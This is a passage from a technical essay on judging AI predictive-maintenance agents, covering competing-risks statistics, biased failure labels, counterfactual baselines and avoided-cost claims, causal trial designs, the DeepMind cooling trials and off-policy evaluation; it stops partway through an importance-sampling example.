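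The crew then misses a random sample of the coming failures, so the failures that do occur are typical of all those that would have occurred:

P(X ≤ t | X < Z) = F_X(t)

If there is no other censoring, the plain average of the completed lifetimes is therefore the right estimate of the mean life here, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is wrong. The reverse was true for the fleet on a fixed schedule, where the plain average was badly wrong. An evaluator can't safely use either method without knowing why the crew acted when it did.

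If the random signs assumption holds, then at every age t, the share of all recorded preventive jobs already done must exceed the share of all recorded failures that have already happened. An evaluator can check this condition. The assumption is false if the records violate it, and possible but not proven if they satisfy it. The independence assumption cannot be checked from such records, because independent risks could have produced any of them.

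The repair alert model adds a description of when the crew steps in. For a component that would fail at age x, and on which the crew works before then, the probability that it has done so by age z is

P(Z ≤ z | Z < X, X = x) = G(z)/G(x), for 0 < z ≤ x

G is an increasing function that starts at zero, and its slope at any age measures how alert the crew is to failures at that age. A simple choice is G(t) = t^β. The average time of preventive work on a component that would fail at age x is then xβ/(β + 1). Because random signs makes the crew's success independent of x, the same fraction applies to the averages:

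E(Z | Z < X) = [β/(β + 1)] E(X)

On average, the crew intervenes halfway through the component's life at β = 1 and 90% of the way through at β = 9, so little useful life is wasted when β is high.

| Assumption | Meaning | Estimate of F_X |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The crew's timing has nothing to do with condition | Kaplan–Meier, with preventive work as censoring |
| Random signs | The crew catches the same share of coming failures at every age | Distribution of the failures that occurred |
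| Repair alert | Random signs, and G describes how early the crew steps in | The same, with estimates of the crew's timing |

The random signs assumption can easily be false too. Suppose half of a plant's pumps would fail at age one from faulty assembly, and half at age five from wear. Faulty assembly gives little warning, so the crew prevents only 20% of those failures, but 80% of the wear failures. The recorded failures then have an average age of 1.8 years, although the pumps would last three years on average if the crew never intervened. An agent can break the assumption in the same way if it watches old machines more closely than new ones.

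### Radios and offshore equipment

Lindqvist and Langseth applied the repair alert model to two sets of records. The smaller set covers a single mechanical component in OREDA, a database of offshore equipment. It has 12 critical failures and 29 non-critical ones, in which the component was degraded or beginning to fail. Lindqvist and Langseth treat the non-critical failures as preventive work. They treat another 37 records, which end because the component failed in some other way, as independent censoring.

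The larger set comes from one airline's radios. Crews removed radios that seemed to have failed and sent them to a maintenance centre. The centre confirmed the failure in 218 cases, and in 107 others the radio worked when tested. A further 44 radios were still in use when observation stopped.

Both sets passed the timing check. Lindqvist and Langseth assumed a constant failure rate. To fit the model, they estimated the unseen failure times from the current parameters, re-estimated the parameters as if those times were known, and repeated both steps until the results settled.

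| | Offshore component | Radios |
|---|---|---|
| q, the share of coming failures caught early | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 95% confidence interval for q | 0.46 to 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| β | 1.00 | 4.44 |
| 95% confidence interval for β | 0.55 to 2.74 | 2.08 to infinity |
| Average time of early action, as a share of mean life | 50% | 82% |

For the offshore component, this means that people caught about three in five critical failures while they were still developing, on average halfway to the failure. The halfway point is a rough estimate because there were only 12 critical failures, and the interval for β gives a range of 36% to 73% of the component's life.

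The choice of assumption changes the result a lot. Lindqvist and Langseth print all 78 offshore times, in the database's own units, so methods are easy to compare. The 12 critical failures happened at an average age of 31. The repair alert model gives a mean life of 56, because it allows for the 37 records that other kinds of failure cut short. If the 29 non-critical failures also count as independent censoring and the failure rate is constant, the estimate is the total observed time divided by the number of critical failures, or 1,380/12 = 115. An owner using that figure would expect about half as many critical failures without preventive work as the repair alert model predicts.

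The radio results need a more cautious reading because nobody set out to replace a radio before it failed. An unconfirmed failure may have been an early sign of a real one, such as a loose connection that worked on the test bench. In that case, under the model, a confirmed failure would have followed fairly soon, or immediately if β were infinite. But the crew may also have blamed a working radio for a fault elsewhere in the aircraft, in which case no failure was coming. Manufacturers had the same trouble with disk drives that users returned as failed. The model fits the radio data well enough, but the data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

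#### Judging an agent by q and β

F_X describes the component, while q and β describe whoever maintains it. When an agent takes over maintenance, F_X should stay the same if the load does, and the change in q and β measures the agent's skill. An evaluator needs both q and β, because an agent can raise q by acting early on everything.

Suppose the crew catches 62% of coming failures, at 50% of the component's life on average, and every repair or replacement makes the component as good as new. An agent catches 90%, but at 20% of the component's life (β = 0.25). The average time between jobs is

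E(X) × [1 − q/(β + 1)]

which is 0.69 of the mean life under the crew and 0.28 under the agent. The share of failures that nobody catches falls from 38% to 10%, and a vendor would no doubt advertise that. But components now start afresh far more often, so there are more of them to fail. Failures per year fall by only about 35%, and the plant needs two and a half times as many repairs and replacements.

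### Machines missing from the register

A plant's register usually starts when the software is installed and lists only the machines running then, so it omits any that were already scrapped. Statisticians call this left truncation. Unlike with a censored machine, which appears in the records, the analyst has no sign that a truncated machine existed.

Suppose a plant bought 100 pumps in 2010 and scrapped 60 of them after they failed, all before its register began in 2020. Ten of the remaining 40 fail by 2025. The 15-year failure rate calculated from the register is 25%, but the true rate is 70%.

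The Kaplan–Meier calculation can allow for this if the analyst knows when each machine was installed. A pump that entered the register at age ten should join the count nⱼ only from age ten. The 40 old pumps then support only the claim that a pump that has reached age ten has a 75% chance of reaching 15. Evidence about the first ten years has to come from younger pumps, and if the plant bought none, the register contains none.

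The missing machines can also make age look protective. If some pumps left the factory with a flaw, most of the flawed ones were gone by 2020, so the old pumps in the register are mostly sound. New pumps still include flawed ones and may fail more often. An agent that learned from this register might put off work on old pumps because they are old, even though they are all wearing out. The pattern is real for the surviving pumps, but it will mislead an agent that applies it to this year's pumps when they reach the same age.

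### Labels that a repair has changed

Developers often train a maintenance agent to predict whether a machine will fail within a set period after a reading, such as 30 days. They label each past reading "failure" or "no failure" according to what happened next. When a crew prevents a failure by acting on a high vibration reading, that reading is labeled "no failure", so the data can make high vibration look harmless.

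Suppose an archive has 1,000 high vibration readings, and 600 of them would have led to a failure within 30 days without maintenance. Crews replace the bearing after 990 of the readings and overlook the other ten. Six of those ten bearings fail. In the labels, a failure follows only 0.6% of high readings, although the rate without maintenance would have been 60%. If 1% of normal readings precede another kind of failure, high vibration will seem to lower a pump's risk of failure.

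The same labels would make a test of a finished agent misleading. If an agent raised the alarm at every high reading, the test would count six alarms as correct and 994 as false, although 600 were right. An agent that ignored vibration would score better. The problem grows once an agent is in charge, because its own alarms are labeled "no failure" when they prompt maintenance, and the developer may train the next version on those labels.

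A partial remedy is to treat the 990 readings as censored, since nobody knows what would have followed. That leaves six failures in ten, which happens to be exactly right here, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The remedy also depends on why the crew didn't act. If it overlooked the ten readings by chance, they are a fair sample. If an experienced technician judged those ten bearings harmless, the other 990 were in worse condition, and the estimate is too low. (The crew's reasons also distort comparisons between policies, which need methods of their own.)

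Labels can err in the opposite direction when an operator records a precautionary replacement as a failure, as Backblaze does with its drives. Reliabilityweb notes that one site may remove an item because it is failing and another because it has failed. What counts as failure can also depend on the performance a plant needs. In Reliabilityweb's example, a pump's capacity has declined from 400 litres a minute to 320. The pump is still adequate for a tank that needs 300 litres a minute, but it has failed if the tank needs 350. A vendor that pools records from many plants will mix these definitions unless it also collects the reason for each removal and the performance each plant required.

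### Histories that stop before the end

Some agents learn from the whole course of a machine's wear, not just its last reading. Their ideal training example is a complete history, from new to failure, but such histories are scarce. One standard set of bearing tests has six for training. Plants have far more histories that stop when a crew replaces the part before it fails, and a developer may hope that having more of them will make up for the missing final stage.

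Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, calculated how many more would be needed. They describe wear as a function of τ, the share of its life that a part has used. For wear that speeds up towards the end, as when a crack grows, they use

D(τ) = τ^p

where D is 0 for a new part and 1 at failure. The sensor signal contains random noise of constant strength, so a period in which wear changes quickly is more informative than one in which it barely moves. In their model the information gained at each moment is proportional to the square of the rate of wear, or τ^(2p − 2). If every history stops at the same share c of the part's life, the fraction of the information that remains is

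∫₀ᶜ τ^(2p−2) dτ / ∫₀¹ τ^(2p−2) dτ = c^(2p − 1)

For p = 3, which Le and Nguyen consider typical of bearings, a history that stops halfway through a component's life retains 0.5^5, or 1/32, of the information in a complete history. A developer would need at least 32 such histories to replace one complete history.

That figure is for estimating how worn a part is now. Predicting when it will fail is harder, because small errors early in life become large ones later. The fraction of useful information is then c^(2p + 1):

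| Share of life observed (p = 3) | Histories needed to match one complete history: current wear | The same: time of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 128 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

If wear is steady (p = 1), half-life histories are much more informative, and their two figures fall to 2 and 8. Fewer histories are also needed if their lengths vary. If half stop at 20% of life and half at 80%, the average is still 50%, but about six histories are as useful as one complete history for estimating current wear. Nearly all of the information comes from those that reach 80%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay to run a few parts almost to failure before collecting thousands more short histories.

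These multipliers depend on knowing the form of the wear curve and on having histories that end at a known share of a part's life. Real crews replace parts at a wear limit or on a set date, and nobody knows what share of its life a replaced part had used. Le and Nguyen tested the censoring result only indirectly, by comparing it with published work. It agrees with the common finding that the simplest vibration measures reveal little about a bearing until it has used 60 to 80% of its life. It did badly for batteries, which lose capacity fastest when new. The formula implied that early battery readings were nearly as good as complete histories, but in published tests longer histories improved predictions much more than the formula implied.

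The exact multiplier for a given plant is therefore uncertain, but it is probably large for parts that wear as bearings do. If a vendor has trained an agent on 10,000 bearing histories that all stop at half of life, then under the model those histories are worth at most about 310 complete ones for judging wear, and at most 78 for predicting failure.

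## Choosing what the agent is compared with

Vendors and owners usually describe an agent's results as a saving, such as 40% less steam or $5 million of avoided repairs. The owner can measure steam use and repair costs with the agent running, but to calculate a saving they must be compared with what the same machines would have used or cost over the same period without it, which nobody can measure.

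Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. For machine i, let Yᵢ(1) be the cost if the agent maintains it and Yᵢ(0) the cost if the agent doesn't. The agent's effect on that machine is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

and the owner only ever sees one of the two terms. The counterfactual baseline is an estimate of the average Y(0) for the machines that the agent maintained. Analysts often take the cost of other machines as that estimate. Their comparison then contains two things:

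observed difference = effect of the agent + difference there would have been anyway

Suppose the pumps the agent maintains cost $4,000 a year each and the pumps the crew maintains cost $6,000. If the agent's pumps are newer and would have cost $4,500 under the crew, the agent saved $500 a year per pump, and the other $1,500 of the difference is selection bias.

### Avoided-cost claims

The most common way to value a maintenance agent is to count its alerts. For example, suppose an agent raises 100 alerts in a year and the crew acts on all of them. If an unplanned failure costs $50,000, the vendor reports $5 million in avoided costs.

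That figure is correct only if all 100 machines would have failed. Perhaps only 30 would have failed before their next planned overhaul, when the crew would have replaced the worn part anyway. The avoided cost is then $1.5 million. If the 100 jobs cost $5,000 each, the net saving is $1 million.

Even this comparison assumes that nobody would have noticed the failing machines without the agent. If the crew would have noticed 20 of the 30 on its own rounds, the year without the agent would have cost $100,000 for those 20 jobs and $500,000 for the ten failures, or $600,000 in all, compared with $500,000 for the year with the agent.

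| What the owner assumes | Saving |
|---|---|
| Every alert prevented a failure | $5,000,000 |
| 30 machines would have failed before their next overhaul | $1,500,000 |
| The same, less the cost of 100 jobs | $1,000,000 |
| The same, but the crew would have caught 20 of the 30 | $100,000 |

The last row still assumes that the agent missed nothing the crew would have caught.

It is hard to find out that 30 machines would have failed before the overhaul if crews had ignored the alerts. The wear on the parts that crews removed is some evidence. Where a failure would be cheap and harmless, the owner can also leave a random sample of alerts alone until the overhaul and count how many of those machines fail. An alert about a worn part is valid even if the part would have lasted until the overhaul, so it isn't enough to show that the alerts were valid.

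### Avoided costs in the US military

The US Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining its weapon systems. Since 2002 it has had a policy on predictive maintenance, which means timing the work by a forecast of failure. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) collected the results the services reported. The Army said it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Navy estimated $100 million over five years on its H-1 helicopters. The Air Force said it had eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance on eight cargo aircraft and so avoided $1.2 million. That is about $14,000 an hour, so the figure must include much more than mechanics' time.

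Army officials told GAO that they lacked the metric and the historical data to show that predictive maintenance had caused any improvement in readiness. Some individual cases are still persuasive. In one, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within a few hours.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) was originally meant to check whether predictive maintenance was meeting its cost and availability goals. The auditors dropped that aim during planning because the services had not fully implemented predictive maintenance. Outside tests and pilots, crews were not regularly replacing parts based on forecasts for any weapon system. The department also had no standard code for parts removed because of a forecast, though officials expected to have one by December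 2022. Without a code, it is hard to find those parts later and see how worn they were, which is the evidence needed to correct 100 alerts to 30.

The Navy had done the most to measure results, setting targets for the mix of maintenance work. For the F/A-18 fighter, it wanted to reduce reactive (corrective) maintenance to 20% of the total. But a plant can reach such a target without preventing any failures. If 100 of its 200 jobs are repairs, adding 300 unnecessary predictive maintenance jobs lowers the share of repairs from 50% to 20%.

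GAO made 16 recommendations, and the services had implemented nine by January 2026, according to GAO's tracking page. Seven of the nine were about putting someone in charge or writing a plan. Eight of the 16 were for measurable goals or regular monitoring of results, and of these only the Navy's two were complete. The Navy now tracks unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour and the mean time between failures, among other measures. The Army expected to develop its metrics in 2027. The Air Force had expected to finish its metrics by December 2025 but had sent GAO no update.

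With better metrics, the services will be able to see whether failures are becoming rarer, but they will also need a baseline to learn whether predictive maintenance is the reason.

### One agent, four baselines

"Without the agent" can mean several things, and which one is chosen can matter more than the agent's quality. In the invented fleet of 200 pumps that wear out, an overhaul still costs $5,000 and a failure $50,000. An agent that monitors vibration runs this fleet for $3,900 per pump-year. The present crew, which also uses its judgment, spends $4,500.

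| Baseline | Cost per pump-year | Agent's yearly saving on the fleet | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preventive maintenance for five years | $10,000 | $1,220,000 (61%) | Is it worth maintaining these pumps at all? |
| The old schedule, an overhaul every year | $5,400 | $300,000 (28%) | Is the agent better than the written procedure? |
| The present crew | $4,500 | $120,000 (13%) | What would change if the agent took over today? |
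| A simple age rule, an overhaul every 22 months | $4,070 | $34,000 (4%) | Does the agent add anything to a well-chosen calendar? |

All four savings are correct, but a vendor will prefer to quote the first. If the agent's licence costs $50,000 a year, replacing the crew's judgment with the agent saves $70,000 a year after that expense. Replacing the crew's judgment with the age rule saves $86,000 and needs no licence. An owner who never tried the age rule would buy the agent and be satisfied with it, despite saving less.

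The old written schedule is easily confused with what the present crew does, but crews often depart from a schedule they know to be wasteful. Outperforming a schedule that nobody follows doesn't show that an agent improves on current practice. When deciding whether to buy an agent, the right baseline is the best alternative the owner could adopt, which will often be a simple rule.

Published research uses the easiest baseline too. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best model cut costs by 70.8% compared with a plant that predicts nothing. The data are synthetic and describe 10,000 machine tools, with 66 failures among the 2,000 in the test set. A missed failure costs $25,000, a correctly predicted one $5,000 and a false alarm $500, so the plant that predicts nothing pays $1.65 million.

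Under these prices, a plant that raised the alarm on every machine would pay $1.30 million, saving 21% without any ability to tell a good machine from a bad one. A perfect predictor would save only 80%, because predicted failures still cost money. The 70.8% is still a good result, but the useful range is 21% to 80%, not zero to 100%.

### Before and after

Many owners use the year before they installed the agent as their baseline. Anything else that changed between the two years, such as the load, the weather or the age of the machines, counts for or against the agent.

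Chance also affects the comparison, usually in the agent's favour. If an owner has 200 identical pumps, each with an expected 0.5 failures a year, about 18 of them will fail at least twice in any one year, for a total of about 39 failures. If the owner then hands those 18 pumps to an agent, they can be expected to fail about nine times the next year. This 77% fall is regression to the mean, and it would happen even if the agent did nothing.

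Real pumps differ, so a bad record is partly deserved. Let μ be the average failure rate across the fleet and v the variance of the pumps' true rates. If a pump failed k times last year and nothing about it changes, the expected number of failures this year is

μ + [v/(v + μ)] × (k − μ)

This is exact if failures are independent and the true rates follow a gamma distribution. With μ = 0.5 and v = 0.25, a pump that failed three times in one year would be expected to fail 1.33 times the next year even without the agent, which accounts for more than half of any apparent improvement.

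To correct for this, the evaluator can leave some equally troublesome pumps with the crew and measure how much those pumps improve. Using several earlier years as the baseline also helps, unless the owner chose the pumps because those years were bad.

The same thing can happen to a whole fleet when its owner acts after a bad year. Physiological events in US Navy and Marine Corps aircraft rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in fiscal year 2017. In these events, a suspected fault in the aircraft or the crew's equipment causes symptoms such as dizziness or difficulty breathing. In 2019 the Navy introduced a tool that predicts failures on F/A-18s by flagging degrading components. The Navy told GAO that physiological events then fell by about 80%. In June 2021, when these aircraft and the related EA-18Gs had gone 90 days without an event, the programme office called the tool the primary contributor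 to the decrease, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *HhART helps Super Hornets Growlers hit milestone* (2021).

The tool was one of many changes. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Navy Actions Taken to Improve Safety* (2020) found that the Navy had carried out 189 recommendations from teams looking for root causes, and planned to carry out another 250. It had trained crews, set life limits on components and replaced parts. In two of the eight aircraft models examined, the rate of events had fallen every year since 2017, so the decline there began before the tool arrived. The tool may well have helped, but a comparison with the years before it can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

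### Plants that use predictive maintenance and plants that don't

Comparing different plants in the same year avoids the problem of changes over time but brings back selection bias. In *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery*, Thomas and Weiss surveyed maintenance managers at US factories for NIST, with 71 usable responses. They split the factories by the share of maintenance spending that was reactive. The half that relied less on reactive maintenance had 52.7% less unplanned downtime and 78.5% fewer defects. In NIST's summary of the survey, the quarter of factories that relied most on reactive maintenance had 3.3 times more downtime and 16 times more defects.

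Thomas and Weiss then divided the less reactive half of the factories into two groups. Factories that relied more on predictive maintenance had 18.5% less downtime and 87.3% fewer defects than those that relied more on scheduled preventive maintenance. The predictive group also spent about three times as much on maintenance relative to sales, and lost more than twice as large a share of sales to maintenance delays.

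Thomas and Weiss suggest that firms adopt predictive maintenance because their customers are sensitive to delays and defects. This seems more plausible than predictive maintenance making delays more expensive. If they are right, their explanation may also account for the favourable figures. NIST reports that the heavier users of predictive maintenance were more likely to make goods to order and to compete on something other than cost. Such factories might have few defects whoever maintained their machines.

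The first split is also partly circular. A factory whose machines often break has to spend more on repairs, so its breakdowns put it in the reactive half. Reactive spending and downtime would therefore be somewhat associated even if maintenance policy had no effect on either. The smaller groups contained only about 18 factories each, and Thomas and Weiss say to treat the comparisons as anecdotal evidence.

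### Matching, and a study of 4,000 contracts

An analyst can reduce selection bias by comparing each of the agent's machines with one of the same type, age and load that the crew maintains. This approach needs three assumptions:

- Consistency: a machine's recorded outcome is its potential outcome under the maintenance it received. This fails if "serviced" in the log sometimes means that nobody came.
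- Overlap: every kind of machine could have ended up under either policy.
- Unconfoundedness: among machines that look alike in the records, nothing else that affects failure influenced which ones the agent got.

The last is the most doubtful. If site managers gave the agent the pumps they privately thought were reliable, matching on age and type won't correct for that choice.

*Prescriptive Maintenance with Causal Machine Learning* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of reasoning to more than 4,000 full-service contracts, under which a provider maintains a customer's machine for a fixed price. Before each contract starts, the provider decides how often to do preventive maintenance. More frequent maintenance costs more but should mean fewer failures and overhauls, which here are unplanned replacements of large parts. In the provider's accounts, rescaled for confidentiality,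 the average preventive job cost €73, a failure €104 and an overhaul €207.

The provider may have given more maintenance to the machines it expected to fail. A program that learned from the contracts without correcting for this could underestimate how much maintenance helps. Vanderschueren and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to make the correction. One neural network generates estimates of the outcomes a contract would have had at other maintenance frequencies, and another is trained to distinguish these from recorded outcomes. A third network learns from both the generated and the recorded outcomes to predict the cost of any frequency for any machine. The method then picks the frequency with the lowest predicted cost.

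The contracts couldn't show whether those choices were right, because each had only one outcome. Vanderschueren and colleagues therefore simulated the outcomes. They kept the real machines and the real maintenance frequencies, and generated the number of overhauls from a formula:

overhauls = 7σ(base rate − 0.1 × sensitivity × t + noise)

Here t is the frequency of preventive maintenance and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 7. The base rate and the sensitivity to maintenance depend on the machine's recorded characteristics. A similar formula generated the failures. Because they knew the formula, they could calculate each machine's ideal maintenance frequency and compare the methods with it.

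| Method | Cost above the ideal |
|---|---|
| Corrects for selection, separate frequency for each machine | 7% |
| No correction, separate frequency for each machine | 11% |
| Corrects for selection, one frequency for all machines | 24% |

In this simulation, treating machines individually mattered more than correcting for selection. The correction made little difference when the researchers assigned maintenance at random. It helped more as the assignment depended more on the machine's characteristics, as theory predicts.

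The results show that the correction can work when the records contain everything that influenced the provider. This holds by construction in the simulation, where outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics and independent noise. The formula also assumes that extra maintenance never does harm, although a real crew can reassemble a machine badly. And the provider can't infer from a simulated cost 7% above the ideal whether the method would beat its present schedule in practice.

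Vanderschueren and colleagues acknowledge that no test can confirm unconfoundedness. They suggest asking the people who made the maintenance decisions whether the data include everything they considered. Any owner can do this in an afternoon before trusting a matched comparison.

### Comparing trends

Two other designs use records from before the agent arrived as well as a comparison group.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at plants without the agent from the change at plants with it. If failures fall from 60 to 40 a year at the agent's plants and from 50 to 45 at the others, the estimated effect is −20 − (−5), or 15 fewer failures a year. The two groups may start at different levels, but the design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the agent both groups would have changed by the same amount.

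Wear-out easily breaks this assumption. In the invented fleet without overhauls, expected failures rise from 1.6 in the first year to 11.2 in the second and 30.4 in the third. Suppose an owner gives the agent a fleet entering its third year and compares it with an otherwise identical fleet entering its second. Even if the agent changes nothing, expected failures rise by 19.2 in its fleet and by 9.6 in the other, so the calculation attributes 9.6 extra failures to the agent. If the agent had been given the younger fleet instead, the same calculation would have credited it with preventing 9.6 failures.

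A synthetic control suits an owner with one plant under the agent and several without it. The analyst looks for a weighted average of the other plants that closely matched the agent's plant for a long time before the change. For example, if the agent's plant used 100 MWh a month while plant A used 80 and plant B used 130, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the 100. Once the agent is running, A uses 84 and B uses 140, so the weighted average is 106.4. If the agent's plant uses 101, the estimated saving is 5.4 MWh, or about 5%. A before-and-after comparison would instead show a 1% increase.

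A synthetic control assumes that the weighted average of other plants that matched this plant before the agent was installed would have kept matching it without the agent. The analyst can test the method by pretending that each of the other plants got an agent and seeing how large a saving appears where there was none. With nine other plants, the real one would show the largest saving of the ten about one time in ten by luck alone. Synthetic controls work for energy use, which is read every month, but poorly for failures that happen once every few years, because weights fitted to a handful of failures mostly reflect chance.

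### Randomised and staggered rollouts

If a coin toss decides which pumps the agent gets, the two groups will be alike on average, even in respects nobody recorded. Pairing similar pumps first and tossing a coin within each pair improves the balance. Vanderschueren and colleagues considered random assignment of maintenance levels too expensive, or even infeasible. An owner may more readily accept random assignment to an agent or a crew, because nobody is deliberately withholding maintenance. Randomising doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to see a difference, so a trial at a single plant may still be far too small.

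A randomised trial also assumes that what the agent does to its own pumps doesn't affect the crew's pumps. If both groups share mechanics and spare parts, an agent that books mechanics weeks ahead will leave the crew's pumps waiting, and will look better partly because it has made the baseline worse. Assigning whole plants to either the agent or the crew avoids this but leaves far fewer units to compare.

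The owner should also count every pump in the group it was assigned to by coin toss, even where technicians overruled the agent. Leaving out the overruled decisions would remove the agent's worst advice from its record. With every pump counted, the result describes the agent together with the people who check it, which is usually what the owner is buying.

In a staggered rollout, every plant eventually gets the agent, but in random order. A company with 12 plants might start with three and add three more each quarter. Until the last group joins, the plants still waiting serve as the baseline. This is often the easiest design to get approved, because a company can seldom install an agent everywhere at once. It assumes that waiting plants don't change their behaviour in anticipation, for instance by putting off overhauls until the agent arrives.

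Delayed harm is a serious problem for this design. The company's last three plants join after nine months, and from then on there is no plant without the agent to compare with. If the agent cancels greasing, the trial will end before the first dry bearing seizes. Bearings would later begin to seize at the plants in the order the plants joined, which would be strong evidence that the agent caused the failures, but only if someone was still recording them.

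A common way of analysing such rollouts makes this worse, because it uses plants that already have the agent as part of the baseline for plants that join later. If accumulated neglect raises failures at an early plant from five to nine a month just as a late plant joins, and the late plant stays at five, the agent will appear to have prevented four failures a month at the late plant. The analyst should compare each group only with plants that don't yet have the agent. A company that expects slow effects can keep a few randomly chosen plants without it for several years.

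| Design | Baseline | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same machines earlier | Nothing else changed, and the earlier period wasn't unusually bad |
| Matched fleets | Similar machines under the crew | The records contain every reason for the assignment that also affects failure |
| Difference-in-differences | The change at other plants | Both groups would have changed by the same amount |
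| Synthetic control | A weighted average of other plants | The weights would have gone on working |
| Randomised trial | Machines that chance gave to the crew | One group's treatment doesn't affect the other group |
| Staggered rollout | Plants still waiting | The order is random, nobody acts in anticipation, and effects appear before the last plants join |

### Alternating days at two cooling plants

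An operator can evaluate a process agent on a single plant by switching between the agent and the old controller and comparing the plant's performance under each.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) did this in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, with an agent that DeepMind and Google had developed. The agent controlled the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water to large buildings, choosing new settings every five minutes. The two trials took place at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The baseline was a rule-based controller from Trane, a supplier of such systems. Engineers had tuned it before the trials, so it was a stronger baseline than the agent would face at an average plant.

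For three months at each site, the agent and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers' energy use within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

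The agent used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the mixed building. It kept temperatures and other readings within their limits about as often as the old controller did. It saved more in cool weather and at low load, perhaps because the agent has little to decide when equipment is running near full capacity.

That last result matters to anyone applying the figures to a whole year, because the trials ran between seasons, when temperatures varied widely. If an agent saves 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones, it would save 11.7% in a trial with two cool hours for every hot one, but 8.3% in a year with the reverse ratio. An owner should reweight the results to the local climate before budgeting.

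*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these trials, but notes that they were two live experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. The agent at the ENEOS distillation tower has run for much longer, but its 40% saving in steam comes from a comparison with manual control. Since the agent was in charge throughout that first year, the manual figures must come from another period, so the comparison has all the weaknesses of a before-and-after design.

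#### Effects that outlast the day

Alternating the controllers daily works for comparing energy use because energy use responds quickly. A new flow setting takes effect within about five minutes, and discarding two hours of data is enough to separate one controller's results from the other's.

Wear lasts much longer than two hours. Luo and colleagues note that mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months to years, until somebody cleans it. A hypothetical agent's settings save 10% of the energy at once but leave deposits in the tubes. Each day under the agent adds 0.1% to the plant's energy use from then on, whichever controller is running, and the old controller adds no deposits. If the agent runs the plant for 45 days of a 90-day trial, the deposits add 4.5% to both controllers' consumption by the end, so the comparison still shows a 10% saving. If the agent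 ran the plant every day from a clean start, the saving would disappear after 111 days, and after that the plant would use more energy than it did before.

This design is even less suited to measuring failures. If the agent damages a bearing on Monday, the bearing may seize on any later day, and the old controller is running on half of those days. About as many failures would therefore occur on the old controller's days as on the agent's, even if the agent caused all of them. Discarding more hours doesn't help, because the damage remains until a repair or an overhaul.

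Luo and colleagues left the order in which the chillers switch on and off to the existing system. That order can change only every few weeks and has to balance the chillers' running hours over several weeks, a timescale they judged too different from that of the other decisions. So the trials tested the agent on decisions whose results come quickly, but not on this one, which affects how wear is shared among the chillers.

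Comparing wear requires keeping each machine under one controller for as long as the wear takes to develop. A plant with several similar chillers could alternate daily between the agent and the old controller for three months to measure energy use, and then clean all the chillers. It could then randomly assign half of them to the agent and half to the old controller until the next cleaning, when technicians would measure the deposits in each. This works only if operators can keep the loads on the two halves about equal. Otherwise the agent could keep the tubes in its chillers clean by leaving most of the cooling to the other half.

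## Estimating an agent's results from records of past decisions

All of these designs require letting the agent run some machines, and an owner may want an estimate of its results first. Developers can already train such agents without a live trial. *An Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Maintenance Decision-Making* (2021) describes a policy that learned from past records alone when to keep equipment running and when to send it for repair.

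Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy (the logging policy, here the crew's) to estimate the results of another (the target policy, here the agent's). An analyst can reweight the crew's histories to resemble those the agent would produce, fit a model to the histories and use it to calculate what would result from the agent's decisions, or combine the two methods.

### Importance sampling

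Suppose a crew picks 25 of 100 similar pumps by lottery and postpones their service. An agent would postpone service on 75. The crew's 25 postponed pumps later cost $1,200 each on average and the 75 serviced ones $400, so the crew's average is $600 per pump.

To estimate the agent's average, the analyst weights each pump by the probability that the agent would make the recorded decision, divided by the probability of that decision when it was originally made. A postponed pump gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a serviced pump gets 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The weighted total is 25 × 3 × 1,200 + 75 × (1/3) × 400 = $100,000, or $1,000 a pump.

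With several decisions in a row, the analyst multiplies the ratios. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that the crew takes action a when a pump is in state s, and π₁(a|s) the same probability for the agent. A history of H quarters with total cost C has the weight

w = [π₁(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π₁(a_H|s_H)/π₀(a_H|s_H)]

and the importance sampling estimate from n histories is

(1/n) Σ wᵢCᵢ

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The probability of a history h is the product of two parts: the chance that the policy chooses those actions, and the chance that the pump behaves that way given the actions. The second part is the same under both policies. In the ratio of the two probabilities it cancels, which leaves p₁(h)/p₀(h) = w(h). Therefore

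E₀[wC] = Σ p₀(h) w(h) C(h) = Σ p₁(h) C(h) = E₁[C]

Because the pump's behaviour cancels, the analyst doesn't need to know how pumps wear out. Like matching, the method needs unconfoundedness and overlap (here, the crew must sometimes have done what the agent would do). The analyst must also know how likely the crew was to choose each action.

### Two years without service

Now suppose that a crew looking after 200 pumps deferred each pump's service with probability 0.5 every quarter, again by lottery. An agent would defer every pump's service for eight quarters in a row. After two years without service, 2% of pumps fail. Each failure costs $50,000, and there are no other costs, so the agent's true expected cost is $1,000 a pump.

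The probability that the crew deferred eight times in a row was 0.5⁸, or 1/256. A history with eight straight deferrals has a weight of 256, and every other history has a weight of zero. On average, 200 pumps yield 0.78 histories with eight straight deferrals.

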